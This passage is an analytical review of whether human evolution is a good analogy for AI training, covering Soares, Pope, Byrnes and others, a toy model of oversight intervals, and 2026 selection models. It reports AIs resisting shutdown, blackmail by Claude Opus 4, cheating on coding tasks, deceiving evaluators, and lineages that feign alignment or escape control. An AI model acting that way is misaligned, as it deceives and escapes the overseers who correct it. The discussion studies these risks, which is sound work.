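Soares illustrates the slogan with an imaginary company, OpenMind, that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives that the staff describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. When the AI becomes much more capable, its training against wishful thinking still works because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, but its training to accept being switched off fails because that would interfere with almost any goal.

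Drawing on human history, Yudkowsky also expects AI developers to face a short burst of change in which several safeguards fail at about the same time. He estimates that farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and even farming did not immediately separate human behaviour from fitness. Contraception and many other inventions came later, in a burst that was very short by evolution's standards, while people also began to reflect more and learn more from culture. Many of the conditions that had linked human wants to reproduction then failed together.

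### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In it, two aliens look down at apes on the savannah and try to predict what the apes' descendants will value. The aliens would have little chance of predicting a taste for ice cream, even if they knew exactly what selection favoured.

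*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by three founders of the AI company Mechanize (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), quotes the main claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter and then attacks it. The claim is that there is no simple relation between what developers think they are asking for, what the AI is actually trained to do, which preferences it develops, and how it satisfies them once it has more power. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its developers train it.

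This argument doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. In the book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares compare powerful AIs to captive dragons, which would be equally dangerous as adults however fast they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that slow growth would give people time to notice and fix problems, as they did with cars and aeroplanes.

### What corresponds to what?

Much of the disagreement is about which part of AI development plays the role of evolution. There are at least four proposals, and they lead to different expectations:

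| Comparison | In the role of evolution | In the role of a lifetime's learning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | Gradient descent | The finished AI's own thinking and planning | Its goals fit the training score in familiar situations and come apart from it in new ones |
| Genome as training code | Developers' work on the code and settings | An entire training run | Its values depend on its rewards and data, which developers can study and change |
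| Evolution as the research field | Firms and researchers who try, copy and abandon designs | The training and use of one AI system | AI serves people on the whole, though some systems fail |
| Prompt as lifetime | All of training | What the AI picks up while working on a task | It can move away from its trained goals during a long task and starts afresh in the next one |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the first comparison. Pope prefers the second, in which the genome corresponds to the code that sets up a network and determines how it will learn. Steven Byrnes, who reviews the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also thinks evolution is a poor analogy for training, and replaces it with a story about a designer who is absent while the learner trains. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that if the genome is like code, evolution's failure to make people want fitness suggests that developers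 can't give an AI the right goals just by choosing its network's size and layout and its training settings. But developers aren't attempting that, because they also control what the network learns from.

Jacob Cannell makes the third comparison in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Cannell treats the technology economy and the AI research industry as the outer optimiser, with humanity's goals as its objective and extinction as a score of zero. By that standard, Cannell thinks evolution did very well with humans. But evolution could continue after countless species died out, whereas people could not learn from an AI that killed everyone.

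*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, examines a separate argument that AI systems will undergo natural selection. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks predicts that this will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. These drives would result from competition between AI systems, whatever goals their training had given them.

The fourth comparison fits the way people use language models. The parameters normally stay fixed while a model works, but the model can still learn from its prompt and from what it has written so far. If someone explains the rules of a new card game, the model can play it. In a new conversation, it can no longer play unless the software saved notes. Byrnes observed that the models then available could build on their own discoveries only within one session, or when developers trained them again. A session is therefore a little like the life of an animal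 without culture. Unlike natural selection, developers can read what a model wrote during the session and train it on that text.

These comparisons are compatible. The second describes the mechanism best, since brains and artificial networks both learn through many small changes to their connections. The first describes a risk that remains, because an AI in use may meet situations that its training did not cover.

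### Does AI have an unsupervised inner learner?

Pope objects that nobody trains AI the way evolution made humans. In his account, human progress took off once culture could preserve some of the learning that death had always erased. To repeat this, an AI developer would have to do three things:

- deliberately build an inner learner whose rewards leave out human values
- give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process
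- let it run without any supervision from the outer process

Pope compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from the explosions, because none of them would use landmines.

Pope adds that a very lopsided split would waste computing power. One well-known method for teaching networks to learn quickly used 10 to 40 times as much computation on its inner loop as on its outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop. So developers are not discarding a large amount of learning that a new system could suddenly use.

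The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that the three conditions demand too much. An inner learner is equally dangerous whether or not someone built it on purpose. It only needs to be better than the outer process at the tasks that matter, and a factor of a billion is arbitrary. Supervision helps only if it is effective, and natural selection's supervision of culture has not kept culture in line with reproduction, even though a community whose customs leave it without children has to recruit or disappear. Mowshowitz thinks selection controlled culture better when culture changed slowly.

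The two partly answer different questions. Pope gives conditions for repeating the human leap by the same mechanism, but does not claim that this is the only way AI can go wrong. He accepts that progress could become very fast if AIs did AI research, which they increasingly do, or if they gathered their own training data. But he expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans, and more chances to experiment along the way.

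Pope also expects alignment methods to keep working after such jumps. As a test, he lists eight methods for aligning AI and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the 88 pairs to conflict badly. For example, a method that trains a model on human ratings should still work when developers change the balance between model size and the amount of data. Mowshowitz answers that all these examples come from systems of similar ability, while the dispute is about far more capable systems.

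Byrnes thinks Pope's account of human progress leaves out that people have to pick out the good ideas and build on them, as well as pass them on. If you lock a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, also improved without human examples, but it had a simulator that determined who had won, whereas mathematicians can often judge for themselves whether an idea makes sense.

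An AI that could do all of this would create new options for itself, as people did when they invented birth control and video games. Because the learner causes this change itself, the lag grows with its rate of discovery. When Byrnes wrote, no AI had independently proved a long-standing conjecture, but AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. That brings AI closer to open-ended discovery, though software can check a mathematical proof. Byrnes's harder cases are fields such as law and military strategy, where no program can determine whether an idea is right.

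### One training run or many?

Pope also disputes that humans are an example of training that failed in a new environment. No individual was trained by evolution on the savannah and then began to behave differently in the modern world, as the usual story implies. A woman born 20,000 years ago and one born in 1990 had similar genomes, but each learned her values from the world she grew up in. Pope regards them as two separate training runs of the same design, so a difference in their behaviour is no more surprising than one between two AIs trained on different data.

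Mowshowitz finds little comfort in this. Developers train each new generation of AI on new data, with new methods and more computing power. If values depend so much on the data and conditions of training, developers should expect the values to change too.

The objection weakens the human case as an example of Soares's prediction that a single system will behave well and then stop when its abilities grow. Some of the change in birth rates happened within single lives, because many of the first women to take the contraceptive pill had grown up before it existed. But Pope can reply that people keep learning throughout their lives, so even those women were still in training.

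### Does it help to adjust the network directly?

Natural selection can change only the genome, while gradient descent changes the working network itself. Barnett and colleagues argue that this makes the results of gradient descent much more predictable. They compare evolution to training a program that then trains a network, in which case odd habits in the network would be no surprise. They say a child's upbringing is a closer parallel to gradient descent. If everyone around a child considers it wrong to lend money at interest, the child will very probably think so too.

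*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, in the book's online supplement, acknowledges that selection on our ancestors could learn only a handful of bits per generation and had to fit everything into about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much.

But Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference makes matters worse. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to faking friendship, and the simplest way to build an animal that looks like a good friend is to build one that really is. Gradient descent can fit a vast number of conversational patterns into a network, so the network can sound friendly without being a friend. Similarly, it can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk.

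Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point to empathy in *Human Values Are Contingent*. You may wince when someone drops a rock on their toe, probably because our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a model, and this machinery was not fully separate from their own feelings. An AI has no toes and doesn't start with a brain like ours, so it has to learn about people in some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore doubt that we can raise an AI like a child. An upbringing shapes a child's values through a human brain, and a different kind of mind might respond quite differently to the same lessons.

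They admit that their account of how friendship and empathy evolved is a guess. It shows only that an AI could sound friendly without caring about people, not how often training produces such an AI.

Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent, which might have learned to seek either doors or red things, shows when direct adjustment helps. Suppose that it scores each object it sees by

score = (1 − m) × door + m × red

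Here "door" is 1 for doors and "red" is 1 for red objects, each is 0 otherwise, and m is the weight the agent gives to redness. The correct score is the value of "door". If every door in training is red and nothing else is, the score is correct for any value of m, so gradient descent does not change m, although it could do so directly.

Now suppose that one maze in 100 contains a blue door and a red chair. The agent scores the door too low and the chair too high, each by m. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent on the squared error then halves m about every 170 updates. Gradient descent is very good at removing faults that training exposes, but it has no effect on the others.

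Developers can add such mazes when they think of them. Pope makes a similar point about ice cream in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Our ancestors never encountered ice cream, so selection could not act against a desire for it, whereas developers can penalise an AI for behaviour they don't want. Selection also could not reward our ancestors for caring about inclusive fitness, because they had no such concept. But language models learn about human values from what people write, so training can build on that knowledge.

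Yudkowsky replies that developers cannot safely train an AI in the situation that matters most, where it really could overpower them. They have to train it where failure does no great harm and hope that the results carry over. They could stage a harmless imitation, but Yudkowsky expects that to teach only local habits that a much more intelligent system would outgrow. We can't determine from human evolution whether training on imitations carries over to real opportunities, because that is a question about neural networks.

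### Breeding dogs

In 2026, some critics of the book proposed selective breeding as a closer comparison. Natural selection has no plan for an animal's character, but a breeder chooses which animals reproduce and the conditions they live in. AI developers likewise choose a model's training data and which behaviour to reward.

Dogs are an encouraging example. People have lived with them and bred them for more than 10,000 years. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond strongly to human faces. Most breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and many of the exceptions were bred for aggression. Dogs don't try to maximise their fitness, but their breeders didn't want them to.

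Gradient descent should do better than a breeder in some ways. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear and can only choose between whole animals, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples. Developers can also change what they reward, whereas parents can't rewrite the reward system in the brain of a child who finds bullying rewarding.

Dog breeding is a less encouraging example for very powerful AI. Nobody knows what dogs would do if they became far more intelligent than people. They might keep us as companions, or they might replace us with owners who play with them more. Breeders have never had to make a dog that would be safe even if it could take over the world. They also select for behaviour they can see, so they could select a dog that behaves well only when someone is watching. Yudkowsky argues that AI has this problem too, because people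 who rate an AI's answers make predictable mistakes that a capable system could exploit to earn high ratings.

In a more careful version of the proposal, the smartest friendly animals supervise each new round of breeding. Its supporters think the animals could become far more intelligent than humans before this method broke down. Unlike dog breeding, it would work only if each generation could recognise bad motives in the next.

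### Does direct evidence make the analogy obsolete?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the evolutionary analogy is outdated, because researchers can now train AI systems and observe how they behave in situations that their training did not include. The analogy might have been a reasonable part of a forecast in 2005, when there was nothing better. The paper compares relying on it today to estimating the casualties of the war in Ukraine from the average of past wars, despite having reports from the war itself.

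Barnett and colleagues think this evidence is mostly good. Millions of people use AI every day, in many situations outside the training data, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Models became far more obedient to their users between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them. An AI could be hiding its real motives, but people would need a specific reason to suspect that, just as they would need one to suspect that a colleague's home-made biscuits were poisoned.

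The example of the colleague works partly because we know a lot about people. Nearly everyone who shares biscuits does so for ordinary reasons, and we can safely assume the colleague's brain is like ours. We have much less experience of what neural networks do when they gain new powers. But Barnett and colleagues are right that believing in a hidden motive requires more evidence than the fact that one is possible.

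Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence six kinds of behaviour that developers did not want, which they attribute to "alien drives". These include blackmail by Claude Opus 4, persistent cheating on programming tasks by an earlier Claude model, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human failings, and that models rarely show them. A reader of their essay objected that motives needn't be alien to be dangerous, since an ordinary selfish person with superhuman powers would also be a threat.

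Soares had explained in advance why good behaviour would not reassure him. An AI can learn to answer moral questions because it understands what people think, just as chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do. That doesn't mean a much cleverer chimpanzee would be more likely than a much cleverer squirrel to give up hunger for the sake of fitness. Soares says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He does not specify the levels and only hopes he would recognise them. He admits that on his model most sceptics will remain unconvinced until it is too late.

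This makes his prediction hard to test, which is Barnett and colleagues' main complaint, but the prediction could still be true. Bad behaviour that appears only when an AI could get away with it would not show up in ordinary use, so good behaviour by weaker systems is limited evidence about stronger ones. It is still evidence, and anyone who discounts it should say which observations would count.

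### A weak claim and a strong one

People in this debate often combine two claims. The weak claim is that selecting for X can produce a mind that doesn't want X. The strong claim is that it usually will, including in AI training.

The weak claim needs only one example, and humans are one. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts it. The claim is useful against anyone who assumes that an AI will want whatever its developers rewarded. It also survives every objection to the analogy, since all of them are compatible with the fact that selection favoured reproduction and produced people who care about other things.

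The strong claim is about how often this happens, and a single case is weak evidence of frequency. If you knew nothing else and considered every possible frequency equally likely, your estimate of the chance of failure would start at one half, and seeing one failure would raise it to two-thirds. That leaves a one-third chance of alignment, which is far from "vanishingly unlikely", even if you treat evolution and AI training as the same kind of process.

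The human case also tells us less if it would have turned out the same way whatever is true of minds in general. Suppose you give a 30 per cent chance to a general tendency for capable minds to abandon what their training selected for, and that this tendency would certainly have produced the human result. How far the human case should move you depends on how likely the result was without it:

| Chance of the human result without a general tendency | New estimate that the tendency exists |
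|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

Pope's view is close to the bottom row. He thinks that a process with evolution's two levels would have led to this result anyway, so we learn nothing about AI from the fact that it did. Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their fitness, everyone would have taken that as good news about AI, so the actual outcome must be at least slightly bad news. The logic is right, but the news may be only slightly bad. If a genome could hardly have encoded a desire for fitness, people were almost certain to lack that desire, and we learn little about AI from the fact that they do.

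Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that gradient descent has a wider information channel than evolution. He replied that human intelligence is the only known case in which an outer process produced a general inner intelligence, and that people who set it aside usually favour cases that lack this feature. A speaker in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* similarly grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that the differences affect the lesson. This is a reason to take the human case seriously, but we can't estimate a frequency from one case.

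Even if the strong claim is true, it does not by itself imply disaster, because an AI could want something slightly different from what its developers intended and still treat people well. Soares separates these two issues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He thinks it should be uncontroversial that people trade fitness off against other things they value. His more controversial claim is that if an AI valued goodness only the way people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. People want children, but they also want many other things, and the more options they have, the more often they choose those other things instead.

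The best support for the strong claim is the argument that training corrects false beliefs wherever they cause errors, but corrects goals only where they affect the score. This argument doesn't come from evolution. One reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* made the more general point that you can't work out how a network achieves a good score just from knowing that it does, and so you can't predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers can test this on AI systems by training them in one set of conditions and observing them in another.

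## What does the comparison imply for fast AI under slow human oversight?

Developers can test an AI system in unfamiliar conditions before releasing it, but an AI that keeps learning after they stop watching may end up in conditions that nobody thought to test. Steven Byrnes, who considers evolution a poor model of AI training, illustrates this problem in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* with a story about a designer called Ev.

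### The story of Ev

Ev is a demigod who designs humans in Africa 100,000 years ago. She wants their behaviour to serve their inclusive fitness about as well as their circumstances allow. She gives them brains that learn and innate rewards that she has good reasons to include. Injuries hurt, sweet food pleases a hungry person, and new places are interesting, so people explore. She tests the design on groups of humans, adjusts it until they do well, then leaves and returns in 2025.

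Much of what Ev finds surprises her. Some people care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Some dislike the drives she gave them and alter them, taking Ozempic for hunger or Adderall for attention. The interest in new places now keeps people indoors, exploring video game landscapes. The drives still work as she built them, but she never managed to make people want fitness itself. This hardly mattered in her test environment, where the drives led to much the same behaviour as wanting fitness would have. It mattered more as people gained the power to change their surroundings.

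In Byrnes's analogy, Ev represents the programmers of a future AI, and her absence represents a period in which AI systems work things out and act on them without anyone following in detail. Byrnes imagines that she has also designed wasps and trees, and checked on each after 5,000 generations. When those surprised her, the cause was usually an external change, such as a colder climate. Humans changed their own world, faster than any of her other creatures, and they are still changing it. Byrnes therefore expects that another 100,000 years would surprise her even more, whereas Quintin Pope treats the rise of culture as a jump that could happen only once.

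The story doesn't settle whether Ev should be pleased. If people one day replaced their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute, she might see it as a success or a catastrophe, depending on exactly what she had wanted, which she may never have considered.

Byrnes hopes that programmers will do better than Ev but expects some to be careless. Even careful programmers would have to predict what an AI will choose among options that nobody has invented yet, which is a problem for the objection that a cleverer designer would have foreseen ice cream. We can't use a made-up story to estimate how often an AI's unforeseen choices would be bad, but we can use it to separate the quality of a design from the length of time the designer stays away. Programmers have some control over both.

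### Three ingredients of open-ended learning

Byrnes attributes human progress to people generating ideas, selecting the better ones, and accumulating them so that new ideas build on old ones. Natural selection does the same with genetic variants. Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture deals mainly with generating ideas. An AI that could only generate ideas could still help researchers, but someone else would have to throw out the bad ones.

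Evolution selects only by trial, while people also select by judgement, which Byrnes calls discernment. Most research needs both, since a scientist has to judge which experiments are worth running.

When Byrnes wrote the essay, he thought that publicly available AI models didn't have the full set to any significant degree, because what they worked out in one session didn't carry over to the next. By contrast, a person who notices a mistaken belief can drop it for good, and scientists in a healthy field remove such mistakes from the textbooks.

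That claim is now out of date in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI set roughly 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts how the agents tried different approaches, shared their findings and built on the promising results. After about 88 hours, the agents had proved that a singularity, a point where the equations break down, can form in a fluid under smooth external forcing. They then spent 17 hours writing out the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

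That run had all three ingredients. The formal check came at the end, so for most of the run the agents apparently had to judge for themselves which ideas were promising. Byrnes had granted that AI models could judge ideas, but not that they could keep building on the results, as these agents did for more than three days. But mathematics also has an automatic check, and Byrnes thinks an AI's own judgement matters most in fields without one.

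AI research is a less clear case. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their own code and keep the successful changes for later generations, and AIDE², a research agent that also rewrites itself. These systems' improvements last, but are only as good as the evaluations that select them. Byrnes also distinguishes this kind of self-improvement from what surprised Ev. People got from stone tools to nuclear weapons by learning, with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. The agents working on fluid flow are closer to that than a program that rewrites itself is. It is harder to tell whether AI can make similar progress in law or business, where a bad idea may look good for years.

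### How much room does the learner have?

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) treats Ev's absence as an example of "optimization slack", the room an inner learner has to develop before the outer process corrects it. Correction can come late, carry little information about what went wrong, or act on something only loosely connected to the learner's behaviour, and natural selection has all three weaknesses.

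On this view, the danger depends on how closely people supervise an AI, whether or not its development resembles evolution. A system has little slack if people rate every answer it gives during training, and a lot if it chooses its own training data and changes how it learns. The essay has no settled way to measure slack, but suggests counting the computations a model performs between rewarded actions. It also proposes training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then comparing how well their good behaviour carries over to a new situation.

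One commenter doubted that measuring slack would settle the argument. People on Pope's side think there is little slack, and would worry if there were a lot. Those who agree with Eliezer Yudkowsky would worry even if there were little, because people may be unwilling or unable to act on what they see. For example, a company could receive alarming reports every hour and ignore them all.

### A model of the oversight interval

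The oversight interval is the time, or the amount of AI activity, between effective human checks. A simple model, adapted from the formula for a population that lags behind a moving optimum, shows how this interval interacts with an agent's speed. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an agent's behaviour moves away from what its overseers want by k units a day. They check it every T days, and each check removes a fraction c of the gap. The gap just before each check then follows this rule:

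new gap = (1 − c) × old gap + k × T

The gap stops growing when each check removes as much as the agent has added since the last one, so that c × gap = k × T, or

steady gap = k × T / c

If k is 0.1, the checks are weekly and each removes half the gap, the gap settles at 1.4 units just before a check and 0.7 just after. Now suppose the agent becomes ten times faster. If its behaviour shifts by the same amount per task as before, k rises to 1. The overseers could respond in several ways:

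| Response to the faster agent | T (days) | c | Gap before a check | Gap after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7 | 0.5 | 14 | 7 |
| Perfect weekly checks | 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Ten times as many checks, equally good | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Ten times as many checks, but hurried | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.3 |

Even with perfect weekly checks, the gap reaches 7 units, because the agent now does as much work between checks as it used to do in 70 days. Checking ten times as often restores the original gap only if each check is as good as before.

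An agent that works ten times as fast may drift less than ten times as fast, because shifts in different directions partly cancel out and a more capable agent may make fewer mistakes per task. It could also drift more than ten times as fast, for instance if it learns from its own mistaken output.

The formula fails when the checks miss some of the drift. If overseers miss a tenth of the original agent's drift, the visible gap settles at 1.26 units before each check, but the hidden gap grows by 0.01 units a day and reaches 3.65 units after a year. For the faster agent, the hidden gap reaches 36.5 units in the same time.

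It also fails when a later check can't undo the harm. If an agent sends private medical records to a stranger on Monday, a check on Friday won't get them back. Suppose the chance of irreversible harm is 1 in 10,000 for each day's work at the original speed. Over a year, the chance is about 4 per cent. At ten times the speed, it is 31 per cent. Checking afterwards doesn't reduce this risk, so overseers would have to prevent the act, for example by limiting the agent's access or requiring approval first.

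Finally, the checks may push the agent towards the wrong target. In Lo and Zhao's model, agents generate variants of themselves and keep the ones that an evaluator rates best. Generating more variants always speeds up adaptation, but if the evaluator has the wrong target, the agents reach that target sooner. For example, suppose one action succeeds in 70 per cent of generations and another in the remaining 30 per cent. In their framework, a population grows fastest in the long run if 70 per cent of its members take the first action. If the evaluator's target were an even split, the population's growth factor would typically be about 8 per cent lower in each generation, even while the agents' ratings improved. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct this, though perhaps slowly.

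### What human overseers can do

Human learning went effectively uncorrected by evolution for 100,000 years, but programmers don't have to leave an AI uncorrected for that long. Unlike natural selection, they can test an AI before release, read its written reasoning, examine the network's internal activity, and stop it halfway through a task. If they find out why it went wrong, they can often correct every copy at once.

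Byrnes thinks supervising an AI while it runs is more valuable than testing it beforehand. He has seen a lot of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet he has little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. Similarly, an AI running a company would have to keep working out things that no test had covered.

Less supervision might be enough if good values carried over to new situations by themselves. Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that they probably do, and more reliably than skills. In a common training method, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Millidge took the idea from a paper on this method, which remarks that the reward model usually generalises better than the main model.

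The argument rests on the idea that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one. Young children can tell when things aren't going their way long before they can do much about it. A reward model can work well even as a small addition to a much larger network. Like Pope, Millidge notes that language models learn about human values from ordinary text. Finally, a cautious AI can judge any outcome it is unsure about to be bad, but it can't act effectively in an uncertain world just by assuming the worst.

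Byrnes points out that he is firmly against making a super-plague, even though he has no idea how to make one. People could similarly give an AI preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do.

Millidge acknowledges that developers still have to decide whose values to use, and that a model trained hard against a reward model may find the reward model's weaknesses. Soares's objection also applies here, since an AI can judge an action correctly without caring about that judgement. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that the main obstacle is not AI systems misunderstanding what their supervisors want. Training favours simple solutions, which, according to the essay, helps competence carry over to new situations more than it helps good behaviour.

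OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests whether extra training on documents about aligned AI improves a model's behaviour. It did in situations close to those documents, but not in more realistic conversations and agent tasks, where the model scored about the same as it did after training on documents about misaligned AI. OpenAI calls these early results and hopes that other versions of the method will work better. The results count against assuming that good behaviour will carry over to new situations by itself, but they don't test Millidge's claim that judging is easier than doing.

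### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes accepts that an AI with a robust motivation to be helpful could act on it in many new situations, but he doubts that the motivation would survive a long series of new ideas and options. People who love beautiful views used to climb hills to see them, and can now get some of the same pleasure from a video game. An AI that designs proteins might likewise find new ways to satisfy whatever its training made rewarding, instead of applying all its ingenuity to designing them. Byrnes doesn't consider this outcome certain, but he thinks it would be unsafe to ignore.

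Even an AI that reliably did what people wanted might not be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses although, in Byrnes's view, the risk of a leak far outweighs the benefits. To persuade officials to stop funding it, an AI would need good judgement that didn't come from their preferences. Millidge's argument is about AI that understands and follows human preferences, so it doesn't cover this case.

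Programmers might do better than evolution by making a concept such as helpfulness the AI's explicit goal. Byrnes doesn't think this is bound to fail, but he leans towards pessimism because there is no precedent for such a goal lasting through open-ended learning. He also mentions giving AI systems human-like social and moral drives and accepting whatever they come to value, much as people entrust the future to their children.

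A commenter on the essay was more hopeful, arguing that if each new model is only about 10 per cent more capable than the last, methods that work on one should mostly work on the next. The commenter added that models also learn from court rulings, philosophy books and millions of personal stories, which guide them in much more detail than the few drives Ev supplied. Byrnes answered that experience with models that can't learn open-endedly is little help in understanding models that can. That answer is weaker now, because AI does something close to open-ended research in mathematics and developers can study the systems that do it.

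Another reason for optimism is that people may stay involved at almost every step and explain what they want whenever a discovery creates new options. Byrnes wrote that most people used AI this way at the time, but he didn't expect it to last. If AI made a researcher ten times as productive, the researcher could hardly approve every step.

### Can people keep up?

Software companies have already run into this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. Each active developer submitted about 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026. By then, AI was writing roughly 90 per cent of them.

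The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by an automated AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. As a result, the number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold.

Human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than comparable changes to go from first human review to acceptance, which suggests that work was piling up at that stage.

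He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But both measures can miss security flaws and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with many new projects and no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools.

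If the AI reviewers catch what people would have caught, the company's effective oversight interval may not have lengthened. People can test whether they do by rechecking a random sample of what the AI approved. A shift in an AI's aims may be harder to detect than broken code, which often fails when someone runs it, because the AI's code could still pass every test.

The same pressure exists in academic publishing. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author can now produce more plausible papers in a weekend than a conference committee can read in a reviewing round. Reviewers used to take polished writing as a sign of careful work, but with AI, polish takes almost no effort. Kostakos proposes that reviewers largely ignore the writing, and expects that in the long run AI will both write papers and review them.

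### When people select among AI systems

Overseers also decide which AI systems to keep, copy and build on, so they affect later systems much as a breeder affects later dogs. Several papers from 2026 model this process by treating AI systems as lineages in which more successful systems have more descendants.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while people decide how much computing power or other resources each system gets, which determines its fitness. The AIs redesign their successors in a directed way, unlike random mutation, but fitness is still not guaranteed to rise over time without further assumptions. If deceiving the human evaluators gets a system more resources than its real ability alone would, selection favours both ability and deception.

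Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives every simulated model a set of beliefs. Each belief has a true value to the world and a separate effect on the model's score in alignment tests. Models with higher scores have more descendants. A belief is deceptive if it does harm but improves the score. When test scores were unrelated to true value, about 35 per cent of beliefs ended up deceptive, compared with 25 per cent expected at the start. When test scores matched true value perfectly, no beliefs ended up deceptive.

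In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from a beneficial, a neutral and a deceptive group. Even when only a tenth came from the deceptive group, 32 per cent of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Selection may not explain the whole rise, because the final count treats any harmful belief that improves the score as deceptive, and the other two groups can also contain such beliefs.

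Eicher then tried several remedies. Better evaluators reduced deception but also lowered the models' test scores. On its own, changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the models' true value. Combining both remedies with mutation, which introduces new beliefs, increased true value and reduced deception without lowering test scores. Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so we can't tell whether all three were necessary. The simulation also treats beliefs as separate items with fixed values and assumes all evaluators are alike.

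In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people even though doing so slows their own spread. They divide behaviour into aligned actions, which serve people, and self-directed actions, which only help a system make more copies of itself. All copies of a model can fail together, for instance because of a fault in shared hardware, and people may then prefer to restore the copies that helped them. Helping people can therefore improve a system's chance of surviving such a failure, even though it slows the system's spread the rest of the time.

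Suppose such failures happen in 2 per cent of training cycles and helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources. If restoration is the only reward, selection favours helping at most 20 per cent of the time, even when people always recognise the helpful copies. It favours never helping if people restore the right copies less than about 86 per cent of the time, or if the systems can do a fifth as much to restore themselves as people can do for them. But if people also reward helpful copies enough in normal times to make up for the resources they use in helping, selection favours always helping.

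Lo and Zhao also model punishment. People reduce the number of copies that a self-directed system can make, but they misjudge one system in ten. A system can also pay 15 per cent of its growth to look aligned, or 20 per cent to spread beyond human control. The table gives each type's growth compared with a self-directed system that nobody punishes:

| Reduction in copies | Self-directed | Truly compliant | Looks aligned | Escapes control |
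|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

In this example, compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty doesn't deter self-directed systems, and a stronger one does too much damage to compliant systems that people punish by mistake. If better evaluation halved the number of mistakes, compliance would win at any penalty above about 11 per cent, even a severe one.

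These models describe which behaviour spreads and leave out what an AI is trying to do. They use only simple rules to represent the companies that decide which AIs to copy. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions because nobody can yet measure most of the quantities involved.

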